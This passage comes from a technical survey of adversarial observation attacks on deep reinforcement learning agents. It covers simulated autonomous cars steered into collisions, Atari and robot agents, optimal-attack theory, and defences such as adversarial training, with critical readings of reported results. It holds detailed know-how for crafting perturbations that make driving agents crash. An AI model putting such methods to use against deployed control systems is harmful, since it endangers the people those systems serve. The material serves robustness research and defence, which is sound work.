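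The victim drives a car in the traffic simulator SUMO and has to turn left across traffic at a junction without traffic lights. It observes its own speed and direction and the movements of the six nearest vehicles, and it controls only acceleration and braking. An episode lasts at most 30 steps. At each step, its reward is its speed as a fraction of the maximum, minus 1 if it collides.

Fan and colleagues give their adversary a reward of 1 for a collision and 0 for anything else. A reward of $-r_t$ would give it the wrong aim. A car that drives at full speed and crashes at step 17 has a return of 16, while one that stands still for 30 steps has a return of 0, so an adversary trained to minimise return would hold the car back and avoid the crash.

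The results for a victim trained with PPO, with perturbations from the fast gradient sign method, show how little the lost reward says about safety:

| Attack | Collision rate | Attacks per episode | Victim's reward | Average speed (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 0 | 25.7 | 13.1 |
| Random target action, every step | 46% | 25.8 | 16.9 | 9.8 |
| Learned target action, every step | 98% | 17.4 | 14.8 | 13.6 |
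| Learned timing and target action | 96% | 2.5 | 15.7 | 13.5 |
| Same, with direct control of the action | 100% | 1.6 | 14.2 | 13.7 |

The random attack and the learned attack with few interventions reduced the victim's reward by similar amounts, but the learned attack caused twice as many collisions. The random attack removed much of the reward by slowing the car down.

Across four victims and two perturbation methods, the adversary with limited attacks caused collisions in 88% to 98% of episodes, with an average of 2 to 3.5 attacks. The every-step adversary caused collisions in 79% to 100% of episodes and made only 17 to 23 attacks, because most of its episodes ended early with a crash. Against a victim trained with the algorithm SAC, the every-step adversary using projected gradient descent caused collisions in 79% of episodes, compared with 98% for the limited adversary. An adversary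 that has to attack at every step cannot leave the victim alone when the victim is already driving towards a collision.

One of the victims was trained to drive with FNI-RL, a method designed for safety. It collided in 2% of episodes without an attack and in 89% to 94% under the limited attack. Fan, Wei and colleagues (2025) argue in *Robust Driving Control for Autonomous Vehicles* that even methods meant to protect driving agents against attacks usually train them against short-sighted adversaries, which leaves them less able to handle strategic ones.

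*Less is More* reports in its summary a collision rate above 90% "within three attacks in most cases", but three is an average, and some episodes needed many more. When Fan and colleagues trained adversaries with limits of five to ten attacks, the average number of attacks stayed between 2.6 and 3.6 and did not rise steadily with the limit. When they imposed a limit of three or four attacks in testing, the collision rate was above 70% in most cases. They give the attack rate as about 10% of the steps in an episode. That is correct for three attacks in 30 steps, but if a crash ends the episode after 17 steps, the rate is about 18%.

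Some of the failures occurred because lighter traffic left fewer cars to hit, not because of the perturbations. Even an adversary that controlled the car's acceleration directly caused collisions in only 70% to 84% of episodes in lighter traffic, compared with 94% to 100% in normal traffic. Fan and colleagues call their attack black-box, but the perturbation methods they use normally need the victim's gradients.

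### Guidance from earlier attacks

The 2025 attack by Fan, Lei and Chang, *Sharpening the Spear*, builds on *Less is More*. The adversary faces the same two limits, $\Gamma$ and $\varepsilon$, and still maximises a discounted reward for collisions, but a collision now counts only if an attack caused it. This correction is useful because, even without any attack, one victim in the 2024 experiments crashed in 20% of episodes and another in 32% when traffic was light. Some of the reported collisions would therefore have happened anyway.

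Fan and colleagues say that discounting encourages the adversary to reach its goal in as few time steps as possible. But an early collision may take more attacks than a later one. With a discount factor of 0.99, a collision at step 10 is worth 0.90 and one at step 15 is worth 0.86, so the adversary would prefer the earlier collision even if it took four attacks and the later one took only one. Only the limit $\Gamma$ restricts the number of attacks.

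Because such a limit restricts exploration, they give the adversary examples to learn from. They run several adversaries, trained with the 2024 method, in different traffic situations and keep only the episodes in which the attack succeeded. They also discard many of the steps without an attack. This leaves 250,000 examples, each consisting of a situation and what the adversary did in it.

Next, they train a set of networks, which they call the expert, to imitate these examples. The expert is often a poor attacker. With $\Gamma=4$ and $\varepsilon=0.05$, it caused collisions in 51% of left turns but only 16% of episodes in a second scenario, in which the car joins a main road from a slip road. Larger perturbations raised the collision rate in left turns but not on the slip road, where doubling $\varepsilon$ reduced it to 8%.

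Finally, they train a new adversary by reinforcement learning and penalise it for acting differently from the expert. Its objective is

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[\,\text{usual PPO objective}\;-\;\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^{\mathrm{adv}}\,\Vert\,\pi^{e})\,\bigr],\qquad \beta=\eta\Bigl(\frac1K\sum_{i}(\bar R^{*}-\bar R_i)\Bigr)^{k}.$$

The KL divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the adversary's choices are from the expert's. The adversary's return in a recent episode is $\bar R_i$, the best possible return is $\bar R^*$, and $\eta$ and $k$ are constants. While the adversary fails often, $\beta$ is large and keeps its choices close to the expert's. The penalty shrinks as the adversary improves. With a constant penalty, the adversary would keep imitating an imperfect expert, which would permanently limit its performance.

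Fan and colleagues compared this method with plain PPO and with two other ways of using the expert, one that puts the penalty into the reward and one that sets a fixed bound on the divergence. All four had the same limits, $\Gamma=4$ and $\varepsilon=0.05$. The collision rates are averages over five training runs:

| Victim and scenario | Plain PPO | Penalty in reward | Bound on divergence | Shrinking penalty |
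|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, left turn | 54.7% | 53.5% | 61.5% | 63.7% |
| PPO, slip road | 82.5% | 76.2% | 70.3% | 82.5% |
| SAC, left turn | 72.3% | 78.5% | 76.8% | 81.2% |
| SAC, slip road | 69.8% | 68.2% | 69.8% | 70.3% |
| TD3, left turn | 39.2% | 79.8% | 78.2% | 80.5% |
| TD3, slip road | 65.5% | 59.7% | 54.2% | 56.0% |

The shrinking penalty raised the average from 64.0% to 72.4%, but more than four fifths of that gain comes from one of the six cases, the left turn against TD3. In the other five, the average gain is less than two percentage points, and plain PPO did equally well in one and better in another.

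Plain PPO was also least reliable in the exceptional row, where its collision rate varied between training runs with a standard deviation of 23 percentage points, compared with less than one for the guided adversary. Some of the unguided runs probably never learned a good attack, so the examples seem to help mainly by preventing such failures, which fits Fan and colleagues' argument about exploration. For the left turn against PPO, however, the guided adversary's results varied as much as those of plain PPO. The comparison also does not count the training needed for the earlier adversaries that supplied the examples.

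The formula for $\beta$ may explain the poor result in the last row. The penalty disappears only if the adversary approaches the best possible return. If a scenario is so difficult that no adversary with four attacks can cause a collision much more than 60% of the time, the penalty remains and keeps the adversary close to the expert. An expert that performs badly on the slip road would then keep limiting the adversary there. Measuring progress against the best return the adversary has achieved so far, instead of the best possible return, would avoid this, but it would also weaken the penalty for an adversary that has merely stopped improving.

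## Attacking every step to minimise total reward

The attacks in this section may alter every observation the victim receives, and all but one limit only the size ε of each perturbation. Unlike an adversary with a limited number of attacks, the adversary here does not have to choose which steps to attack or track how many attacks are left. At each step, it looks for the false observation that, together with all the later ones, leaves the victim with the lowest return.

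### The attack as a decision process

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, gave this problem a standard form, the state-adversarial Markov decision process. It adds one element to the ordinary model: a set $B(s)$ of observations that the adversary may show the victim when the true state is $s$. Usually $B(s)$ contains everything within ε of $s$. For a fixed victim that acts on a false observation $\hat s$ from this set, the lowest return that the adversary can force from state $s$ onwards satisfies

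$$\tilde V(s)=\min_{\hat s\in B(s)}\ \sum_a \pi(a\mid \hat s)\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\bigl[\,r(s,a,s')+\gamma\,\tilde V(s')\,\bigr].$$

$\tilde V(s)$ is the value of a state under continued attack. The equation resembles the recursion for $W_k$ on the five-step road, but it has no $k$ because the attacks never run out. The adversary therefore needs to know only the current state. Zhang and colleagues prove that starting with any guess for $\tilde V$ and repeatedly replacing it with the result of the right-hand side converges to the true values. With a discount factor of 0.9, fifty rounds leave less than 1% of the original error.

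The adversary is therefore an ordinary reinforcement-learning agent with reward $-r_t$, as in the tutorial by Radanović and colleagues. Its actions are false observations, and a large penalty rules out those outside $B(s)$. Its best policy is the best possible attack on the victim.

Since $B(s)$ normally includes the true observation, the adversary can also leave the observation unchanged at a given step. This matters in the grid world by Qiaoben and colleagues, where an attack that forces a different move at every step keeps the victim away from the worst outcome.

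The result requires the victim's policy to be fixed and to depend only on the current observation, but the policy need not be a neural network. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, tested it on a grid world where the victim looks up its moves in a table. Without interference, the victim reaches a target worth +1. The adversary can only report a neighbouring square in place of the true one, but this is enough to send the victim repeatedly into a trap worth −1. The weakness is in the policy, so a network that processed its input perfectly would not have protected this victim.

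### Learning the perturbation directly

For larger tasks, the 2021 study trains a neural network as the adversary. Later papers call the method SA-RL. It repeats the following steps:

1. The adversary receives the true state $s_t$ and outputs a change for every number in it.
2. The program clips the altered state so that it stays inside $B(s_t)$, and the victim acts on the result.
3. The adversary records the negative of the victim's reward.
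4. After a batch of such steps, PPO adjusts the adversary's network to collect more of this reward.

SA-RL needs no gradients from the victim, and it learns from rewards that arrive long after a perturbation. The strongest earlier attack on Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, made the robot stop and left it with a small positive return. SA-RL made it walk backwards, and its return became negative.

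The four robots in the study have between 11 and 111 sensor readings each. An Atari agent with the usual four screens of 84 × 84 pixels receives 28,224 numbers, and SA-RL has to choose a change for every one. It learns which changes helped only from the reward, a single number per step. The perturbation network of Tretschk and colleagues also alters every pixel, but it is trained with gradients passed back through the victim, which show how each pixel affects the victim's output. Images are therefore difficult when the adversary has a huge number of possible perturbations and no access to the victim's internals.

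### The director and the actor

*Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* (Sun, Zheng and colleagues, 2021, a different group from the critical point attack's) reduces the number of choices by using the victim's network. A false observation affects the victim only through the action probabilities it produces. In Atari games there are at most 18 of these, however many pixels the screen has. In the paper's attack, PA-AD (Policy Adversarial Actor Director), a director chooses how to change the victim's action probabilities, and an actor finds an observation that produces that change.

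Suppose the victim would go left with probability 0.6, right with 0.3 and stay put with 0.1. The director might choose to move probability from "left" to "stay". The actor then searches $B(s)$ for the observation that moves the most probability in this direction, and might reach 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4. Formally, for a direction $d$, it solves

$$\max_{\hat s\in B(s)}\ \lVert \pi(\cdot\mid\hat s)-\pi(\cdot\mid s)\rVert\quad\text{subject to}\quad \pi(\cdot\mid\hat s)-\pi(\cdot\mid s)\ \text{pointing along } d .$$

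The director learns by reinforcement learning with reward $-r_t$, so it does all the planning. The actor solves a new problem of this kind at every step and does not learn.

The adversary loses nothing by always pushing as far as it can. If the probabilities change in only one state, and along a straight line, the return either rises all the way or falls all the way. Either the full push or no push at all is therefore at least as good for the adversary as any partial push.

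Many victims take the action they rate highest. Against them, the director selects a target action, and the actor looks for the observation that makes the victim rate that action above the others by the largest margin. The director can also select the action the victim would have taken anyway, which leaves its behaviour unchanged. For robots with continuous controls, the director selects a target action and the actor brings the victim's output as close to it as possible.

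### What the optimality theorem guarantees

Sun and colleagues prove that for any environment, fixed victim and ε, a director that solves its decision problem optimally and an exact actor together produce an optimal attack, meaning that no other adversary with the same ε can leave the victim with a lower return from any state. They call such an attack optimal in formulation. SA-RL has the same property.

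The trained attacker is not guaranteed to be optimal, because reinforcement learning with neural networks may never find the best director. The actor is also approximate, usually taking a single step of the fast gradient sign method. For victims that choose their actions at random, the actor also replaces the strict condition on the direction with a term that rewards agreement with that direction.

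Sun and colleagues use MountainCar, in which an underpowered car has to rock itself out of a valley, to show how much training matters. The lowest possible return is −200. After the same number of training steps, PA-AD had reduced the victim's return to −199.45 and SA-RL only to −128. They attribute the difference to exploration, since the rewards are sparse and PA-AD tries only the perturbations that push furthest. A huge choice of perturbations cannot explain it, because the state consists of just two numbers.

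The result of training also depends on settings such as learning rates. On Walker2d, the two-legged robot, Sun and colleagues trained adversaries with 216 combinations of settings. Only one SA-RL adversary reduced the return to between 1,000 and 2,000. Most left it between 4,000 and 4,500. The return without an attack was 4,472. About a fifth of the PA-AD adversaries reduced it to below 2,000. An engineer who trained a single SA-RL adversary would probably have concluded that this victim was safe.

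### Four short-sighted attacks and the optimum

Most earlier attacks compute each perturbation from the current step alone. In an appendix, Sun and colleagues sort them into four types and prove that none is optimal in formulation:

| Attack | What it does at each step |
|---|---|
| MinBest | Makes the victim's best action as improbable as possible |
| MaxWorst | Makes the worst action as probable as possible |
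| MinQ | Minimises the average action value of what the victim does |
| MaxDiff | Moves the action probabilities as far as possible from normal |

The numbers in this version of their main counterexample are illustrative. The victim begins at a junction. With probability 0.7 it continues to a second state, and otherwise it stops and collects 6. In the second state, it takes an action worth 10 with probability 0.9 and one worth 0 otherwise. The second state is therefore worth 9, and the expected return from the junction is 0.7 × 9 + 0.3 × 6 = 8.1.

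Suppose the adversary can shift probabilities by up to 0.2 at the junction and up to 0.5 in the second state. In the second state, it lowers the probability of the good action from 0.9 to 0.4. That state is then worth 4, less than the 6 for stopping. The best attack at the junction therefore raises the probability of continuing from 0.7 to 0.9, which reduces the return to 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 6 = 4.2.

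MinBest does the opposite at the junction. Continuing is the victim's best action when nobody interferes, so MinBest lowers the probability of continuing to 0.5, and the return is 5. This makes the victim less likely to reach the state where the adversary could do the most harm.

In the example, MinBest depends only on which action is best. MinQ also uses the actions' values, 9 for continuing and 6 for stopping, but these assume that the attack ends after the current step. Only the value under continued attack, $\tilde V$, which is 4 for the second state, leads to the right decision. An adversary that relies on action values fails to cause the crash on the five-step road because those values also assume that the attack ends after the current step.

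With only two actions, MaxWorst and MinQ make the same choice as MinBest at the junction. MaxDiff ranks raising the probability to 0.9 and lowering it to 0.5 equally, because the changes are the same size, so it may pick the right one by chance.

Sun and colleagues prove that there are tasks in which no attack satisfying MinBest's rule is optimal. For the other three, they claim only that some attacks satisfying the rule are not optimal, so others may be. With the numbers above, however, MinQ is certain to choose wrongly, and so is MaxWorst when it uses the victim's own action values, so no attack satisfying either rule is optimal in that case.

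MaxWorst can also take its values from the worst possible policy, which avoids assuming that the victim recovers. The counterexample to this version has only one decision, so a lack of foresight can't explain the failure. Suppose three actions are worth 10, 5 and 0, and the victim chooses them with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. If the adversary adds 0.2 to the probability of the worst action, MaxWorst does not distinguish between taking it from the best action, which gives a return of 4.5, and taking it from the middle one, which gives 5.5.

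All of these are proofs that bad cases exist. How much a short-sighted attack loses in a typical task is an empirical question.

### Results at equal perturbation size

Sun and colleagues tested the attacks on Atari agents. All attacks in the same row of the table used the same ε. The entries are average returns over 1,000 episodes, and lower is better for the adversary. The momentum version of MinBest uses ten gradient steps instead of one.

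| Victim and game | ε | No attack | MinBest | With momentum | MinQ | MaxDiff | SA-RL | PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN, Pong | 0.0002 | 21 | −10 | −14 | 14 | 15 | 20 | −21 |
| DQN, RoadRunner | 0.0005 | 46,278 | 17,012 | 15,823 | 5,765 | 36,074 | 43,615 | 0 |
| DQN, Boxing | 0.001 | 96 | 53 | 52 | 88 | 95 | 94 | 19 |
| DQN, Seaquest | 0.0005 | 10,650 | 3,820 | 2,337 | 6,468 | 5,718 | 8,152 | 2,304 |
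| A2C, Pong | 0.0005 | 20 | −4 | −11 | – | 18 | 20 | −13 |

PA-AD produced the lowest average reward in all thirteen combinations of victim and game in the study, including the five shown. In Pong and RoadRunner, it reduced the DQN agents to the lowest possible score. SA-RL barely reduced the reward in most games, as expected given the number of pixels it has to control.

No single short-sighted attack was the strongest of them in every case. MinQ hardly affected the DQN agent in Pong, but it did about 88% of the possible damage in RoadRunner. MinBest did about three quarters of the possible damage in Pong. In these games, a tester who tried several short-sighted attacks would have found most of the weakness without training an adversary, but would not have known how much they had missed.

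The advantage of PA-AD is small in some rows. Against the A2C agent in Pong, its returns averaged −13 with a standard deviation of 6, and those of MinBest with momentum averaged −11 with a standard deviation of 7, so individual match results overlap widely. With 1,000 episodes, the two averages probably differ, but this is little evidence of what another training run would produce. When Sun and colleagues varied one setting of the actor on Pong, PA-AD's average moved between −18 and −20. On Seaquest, the difference between PA-AD and MinBest with momentum is negligible.

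PA-AD's actor takes one gradient step for each observation, while MinQ, MaxDiff and the momentum attack take ten, so the comparison does not give PA-AD a longer search for perturbations. However, PA-AD did benefit from training for 5 million frames against each DQN victim, nearly as many as the 6 million used to train the victim itself.

These perturbations are even smaller than the ones Huang and colleagues used. A change of 0.0002 is about a twentieth of a grey level in an 8-bit image, so here too the adversary has to alter the image just before it enters the network.

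On the simulated robots, the victims were PPO agents, and the results are averages over 50 episodes. Robust Sarsa, a MinQ-type attack from the 2020 study by Zhang and colleagues, trains its own estimate of the victim's action values, designed to be stable under small changes in the observation.

| Task | Sensor readings | ε | No attack | MaxDiff | Robust Sarsa | SA-RL | PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
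| Hopper | 11 | 0.075 | 3,167 | 1,410 | 794 | 636 | 160 |
| Walker2d | 17 | 0.05 | 4,472 | 2,869 | 1,336 | 1,086 | 804 |
| HalfCheetah | 17 | 0.15 | 7,117 | 1,836 | 489 | −660 | −356 |
| Ant | 111 | 0.15 | 5,687 | 1,759 | 268 | −872 | −2,580 |

SA-RL works with so few sensor readings, and on HalfCheetah it did slightly more damage than PA-AD (7,777 against 7,473). Both formulations are optimal, so the two results would have been equal if training had succeeded completely. Therefore, at least PA-AD fell short of the optimum on HalfCheetah, and at least SA-RL fell short on the other three tasks. PA-AD's advantage is largest on Ant, which has the most sensor readings.

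The PA-AD results come from the strongest of 50 trained adversaries, and the Robust Sarsa results come from the best of 30 trained value functions. This suits a worst-case test, but an attack from a single training run would usually do less damage.

### Training victims against these attackers

If the adversary can only change the victim's action probabilities slightly, it should be able to do only limited damage. The 2020 study by Zhang and colleagues turns this into a bound:

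$$\max_s\,[V(s)-\tilde V(s)]\ \le\ \alpha\,\max_s\max_{\hat s\in B(s)} D_{\mathrm{TV}}\bigl(\pi(\cdot\mid s),\pi(\cdot\mid\hat s)\bigr),\qquad \alpha=2\Bigl[1+\frac{\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\Bigr]R_{\max}.$$

The total variation distance $D_{\mathrm{TV}}$ is the amount of probability that moves from some actions to others, and $R_{\max}$ is the largest absolute reward for one step. With a discount factor of 0.99, α is about 19,800 times $R_{\max}$. The values of any two policies differ by at most 200 times $R_{\max}$, so the bound is informative only if no permitted perturbation moves more than about 1% of the probability. The bound is more useful as motivation for a training method than as a guarantee. Zhang and colleagues add a training penalty that discourages the victim from changing its actions when its observation changes slightly. The PPO version is called SA-PPO.

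A smooth policy can still have the kind of weakness that the grid world revealed. The 2021 study by Zhang and colleagues therefore trains the victim and an SA-RL adversary in turns. The victim stays fixed while the adversary improves, then the adversary stays fixed while the victim improves. They call this ATLA, for alternating training with learned adversaries. Sun and colleagues replace SA-RL with PA-AD in the same procedure and call the result PA-ATLA. After training, they fixed each victim and attacked it. On Ant, the returns were:

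| How the victim trained | No attack | SA-RL | PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 5,687 | −872 | −2,580 |
| Smoothing penalty (SA-PPO) | 4,292 | 2,511 | −1,296 |
| Against SA-RL (ATLA-PPO) | 5,359 | 3,765 | 220 |
| Against PA-AD (PA-ATLA-PPO) | 5,469 | 3,694 | 2,986 |

The second and third rows show how quickly a robustness figure can become outdated. Under SA-RL, the strongest attack of early 2021, both victims kept well over half of their normal return. PA-AD, with the same ε, then reduced one of them below zero and the other almost to zero. A return under attack, including the 2,986 in the last row, is only an upper limit on the worst-case return, because a better adversary may push it lower.

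The victim in the third row also has the smoothing penalty and an LSTM, a network that remembers earlier observations, so the gain does not come from the learned adversary alone. In the 2021 study, alternating training without either left the return on Ant at only 33 under the strongest attack of the time. Adding memory raised it to 716, and adding the smoothing penalty as well raised it to 3,765. In theory, memory helps because a victim facing a fixed adversary no longer sees the true state and has to infer it from past observations. In the grid world, a policy with eight memory states recovered nearly all of the lost reward.

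Adversarial training also prepares a victim best for the attacker used in training. On all four robots, the victims trained against SA-RL did slightly better under SA-RL, and those trained against PA-AD did much better under PA-AD. On Hopper, testing PA-ATLA with PA-AD alone would therefore overstate its robustness. Its return under PA-AD is 2,521, about twice ATLA's 1,232, but SA-RL lowers it to 1,529, so its worst-case return is only about 300 higher than ATLA's.

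Smoothing can reduce an agent's reward even when nobody attacks. On HalfCheetah, the smoothed SA-PPO victim earned 3,632 without an attack, about half of what an ordinary agent earned. The PA-ATLA victim earned 6,289 without an attack and 3,840 under PA-AD, still more than the SA-PPO victim earned without one.

Training against PA-AD gave a smaller advantage in Atari games. In BankHeist, with ε at 1/255, the A2C victim trained this way scored 862 under PA-AD, compared with 836 for a victim trained with the smoothing penalty, a difference well within the spread between episodes. At 3/255, the scores were 757 and 644. An ordinary A2C victim scored 436 at 1/255 and 284 at 3/255.

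Planning does not help an adversary that cannot cause a wrong action. A DQN victim trained with the smoothing penalty scored 1,237 in BankHeist, and none of the attacks lowered its score noticeably with ε at 1/255. A mathematical check of the network had shown that, for over 98% of its decisions, no permitted perturbation could change the action. Another robust DQN, trained with the RADIAL method, usually scored about 39,000 in RoadRunner. With ε at 3/255, MinBest reduced its score to 9,808 and PA-AD to 1,366.

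*RobustRLlib* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest recent comparison. It includes 17 robust training methods, among them ATLA with and without the smoothing penalty, and tests across 273 kinds and strengths of disturbance, including random and adversarial changes to observations, actions and the physics of the task. On average, the robust methods did better than standard ones, but both groups did much worse as the disturbances grew. The type of disturbance a method was designed for did not reliably predict where it would do well, so ATLA still needs to be tested against false observations even though it was designed for them.

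### Attacks that use past observations

*Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning* criticises earlier trained adversaries for not relating each perturbation to the ones before it. Its attack, AAT, uses a Transformer that takes in recent observations, actions and perturbations and outputs the next perturbation. The Transformer uses attention windows of several lengths to capture short and long patterns.

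AAT learns from recorded attacks instead of from its own trial and error. Many of these records may be mediocre, so it estimates the advantage $A$ of each perturbation, which measures how much better for the adversary it was than what could be expected in that situation. A good perturbation can then serve as an example even if the rest of its episode went badly. To keep a few wild estimates from dominating, the method uses

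$$\tilde A=\frac{A}{1+\lambda\lvert A\rvert},$$

which is close to $A$ for small values and never exceeds $1/\lambda$ in size. During the attack, AAT predicts the highest advantage available in the current state and generates a perturbation to match it.

The paper reports an improvement of approximately 3% over existing attacks trained on reward. In Breakout, with full access to the victim, the average returns under attack were:

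| Attack | DQN | A3C | TRPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 355.8 | 384.5 | 415.6 | 426.6 |
| Fast gradient sign | 34.3 | 35.5 | 34.6 | 40.6 |
| PA-AD | 46.4 | 53.9 | 48.0 | 65.7 |
| AdvRL-GAN | 32.4 | 9.1 | 34.0 | 38.2 |
| TSGE | 6.4 | 15.3 | 25.5 | 34.3 |
| AAT | 6.6 | 8.2 | 6.0 | 6.9 |

AdvRL-GAN and TSGE are two other trained adversaries. AAT does on average 3% more damage here than the best rival for each victim. The gain is close to zero for DQN and A3C, about 5% for TRPO and about 7% for PPO. These gains look small because the rivals had already removed over 90% of the return. The PPO victim scored 6.9 under AAT, 80% less than the 34.3 it scored under the best rival.

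In the 2020 theory of Zhang and colleagues, history cannot improve the best possible attack on a victim that acts only on its current observation, because there is an optimal adversary that ignores its own past perturbations. If history helped in Breakout, it must have made a good attack easier to learn or supplied information missing from the current screens. These scores do not isolate the effect of history, because AAT also differs from its rivals in its training data and its use of advantages.

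The paper says PA-AD did poorly because it considers only the current state. PA-AD does choose each perturbation from the current state, but its director learns from all later rewards, so it is a planning attack. It did worse here than the fast gradient sign method, whereas Sun and colleagues found the reverse in Breakout, where an A2C victim scored 44 under PA-AD and 86 under MinBest. The two studies used different victims and measured ε differently. AAT limits the Euclidean length of the whole perturbation, while Sun and colleagues limit the change to each pixel. PA-AD may also have trained less well in the later study, which its optimality theorem does not rule out.

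### Perturbations that change what the image shows

Some recent defences use a diffusion model to clean the victim's observation before the victim acts on it. Diffusion models learn to turn noise into realistic images by removing the noise step by step. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025) say in *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* that such defences withstand PA-AD and the other attacks limited by ε, because small changes to the pixels do not change what the image shows. Even with ε at 15/255, a car's camera image still shows the pedestrians at a crossing in the same place after a gradient attack.

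Their own attack, SHIFT, drops the ε limit and uses a diffusion model to generate a different but realistic image. One version, SHIFT-O, follows the real sequence of events and might remove the pedestrians from the crossing. The other, SHIFT-I, continues an imaginary sequence in which the car has already passed the crossing. In both cases, the car drives on when it should brake. The diffusion model trains on ordinary episodes, so the adversary can use it against several victims without retraining.

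SHIFT reduced returns by more than 50% in various environments and overcame all the defences in the study. These results cannot be compared with PA-AD's at a fixed ε, because SHIFT may change any pixel by any amount as long as the image remains plausible.

SHIFT's stated aim is to minimise the victim's long-term return, but its guidance is short-sighted. When SHIFT generates an image $\hat s$, it favours images with a low $Q^{\pi}(s,\pi(\hat s))$, where $s$ is the true state. MinQ uses the same criterion, so SHIFT could make MinQ's mistake at the junction. A director trained on the victim's later rewards could in principle choose the images instead, which might do more damage without making any single image less realistic.

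## Scoring the number of attacks and the damage together

Neither damage alone nor the number of attacks alone is a good way to compare an attack that alters every observation with one that alters three. In *Deep-Attack over the Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Pan and Cambria (2022) combine the two in a single score, which they use both to compare attacks and as the reward for training an adversary.

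### An adversary that attacks or waits

The adversary is a DQN with two actions. At each step it receives the victim's screens and either passes them on unchanged or perturbs them with the fast gradient sign method, projected gradient descent or the Carlini-Wagner method. An attack counts as successful if it changes the victim's action, whatever the new action is. The adversary therefore learns only when to attack, whereas the antagonist attack also learns which wrong action to cause.

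Let $N_t$ be the number of steps played so far, $N_s$ the number of attacks and $N_a$ the number of successful attacks. The short-term reward is the success rate minus the attack rate, and the long-term reward is the normalised fall in the victim's accumulated reward $r$:

$$r_{\text{short}}=\frac{N_a}{N_s}-\frac{N_s}{N_t},\qquad r_{\text{long}}=\frac{R_u-r}{R_u-R_l}.$$

$R_u$ and $R_l$ are the upper and lower bounds on the accumulated reward. The total is $\alpha\,r_{\text{short}}+(1-\alpha)\,r_{\text{long}}$ with $\alpha=0.5$, so a perfect attack would score just under 1.

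Li and colleagues illustrate the score with three attacks on a Pong victim. With bounds of 21 and −21, the formulas reproduce their figures:

| Case | Victim's return | Success rate | Attack rate | Short-term | Long-term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −9.38 | 100% | 56% | 0.44 | 30.38/42 = 0.72 | 0.58 |
| 2 | −8.69 | 100% | 15% | 0.85 | 29.69/42 = 0.71 | 0.78 |
| 3 | −11.44 | 98% | 4% | 0.94 | 32.44/42 = 0.77 | 0.86 |

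The first two cases are a good argument for counting attacks, because their returns differ by less than a point but the first attack intervenes almost four times as often as the second. The third case has both the lowest attack rate and the lowest return, so it would rank first under almost any measure. None of the cases compares an attack that does much more damage with one that makes far fewer interventions, which is when the weighting matters.

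### Results in five games

The main comparison covers five Atari games. These are the total scores with projected gradient descent, which gave the best results:

| Timing | Pong | Seaquest | Boxing | Ms. Pacman | Fishing Derby |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.81 | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| Strategically timed | 0.87 | 0.74 | 0.89 | 0.65 | 0.66 |
| Learned | 0.98 | 0.81 | 0.92 | 0.82 | 0.75 |

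Li and colleagues say their method did better in every case, but it beat both rivals in 12 of the 15 comparisons across all three perturbation methods. It tied with uniform timing in two and lost to the strategically-timed attack in one (0.85 against 0.86 in Pong, with the fast gradient sign method).

The score of 0.98 in Pong is impressive because every component must be strong to reach it. The attack rate can be at most about 4%, and the victim's return must be about −19 or lower. A score of 0.75 is much less informative, because it could come from a handful of successful attacks that do half of the possible damage, or from attacks at half of all steps that do all of it.

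The learned timing transferred poorly between games. For example, the adversary trained in Boxing scored 0.92 there but 0.37 in Pong and 0.29 in Fishing Derby. Li and colleagues conclude that an adversary needs further training in a new game. They also see some transferability, because the adversaries trained in Pong, Boxing and Ms. Pacman still scored around 0.5 in other games.

They also find that the short-term and long-term rewards are negatively correlated for the uniform and strategically-timed attacks. This follows partly from the definitions, since extra attacks usually do more damage but also raise the attack rate, which is subtracted from the short-term reward.

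### Very different attacks that score one half

A score of around 0.5 is weak evidence of how an adversary behaves, because very different adversaries can get it. Suppose an adversary makes one successful attack in a very long episode and the victim still gets the highest possible return. The success rate is 1, the attack rate is nearly 0 and the long-term reward is 0, so the total is about 0.5. An adversary that successfully attacks at every step and does the greatest possible damage has a short-term reward of 0 and a long-term reward of 1, so it also scores 0.5.

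Even an adversary that never attacks can score well if the upper bound is far above what the victim normally earns. The adversaries trained in Seaquest and Fishing Derby probably stopped attacking when they were transferred to the other three games, because both had the same score in each game: 0.04 in Pong, 0.10 in Boxing and 0.48 in Ms. Pacman. The Pong score is also consistent with no attacks. The victim earned 17.91 there without an attack, which gives a long-term reward of 0.07 and, if a success rate with no attacks counts as zero, a total of 0.04.

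If so, doing nothing also scored 0.48 in Ms. Pacman. That score would require an upper bound of around 20,000 points for a victim that normally scored 805. The long-term reward would then lie between about 0.96 and 1, so damage would hardly affect the total.

The success rate causes a different problem, because an adversary can raise it with easy, harmless attacks. Pong's duplicate buttons make such attacks easy. Suppose an adversary attacks 10 times in 1,000 steps and succeeds 5 times. If it then adds 40 successful attacks at moments when the victim's action does not matter, the success rate rises from 50% to 90% and the attack rate only from 1% to 5%. The total rises by 0.18, even though the adversary attacks five times as often and does no more damage.

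The score also depends on how long the episode lasts. The table gives the score of the best plan for each number of attacks on the five-step road, with 10 and −18 as the bounds. The last column assumes that the vehicle then stands still for 95 steps and earns nothing.

| Attacks | Damage | Score over 5 steps | Score over 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 8 | 0.44 | 0.63 |
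| 3 | 9 | 0.36 | 0.65 |
| 4 | 26 | 0.56 | 0.94 |
| 5 | 28 | 0.50 | 0.98 |

Over five steps, a single attack that does damage of 6 scores higher than five attacks that do 28. With the idle time included, five attacks become the best plan. When every attack succeeds, the score is equivalent to subtracting a fixed penalty for each attack, and it leaves the same gaps between plans as such a penalty does. The penalty is the range of possible returns divided by the length of the episode, so a tester who uses the score applies a penalty without choosing its size. Here it is 5.6 over five steps and 0.28 over 100.

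### What "uniform" means

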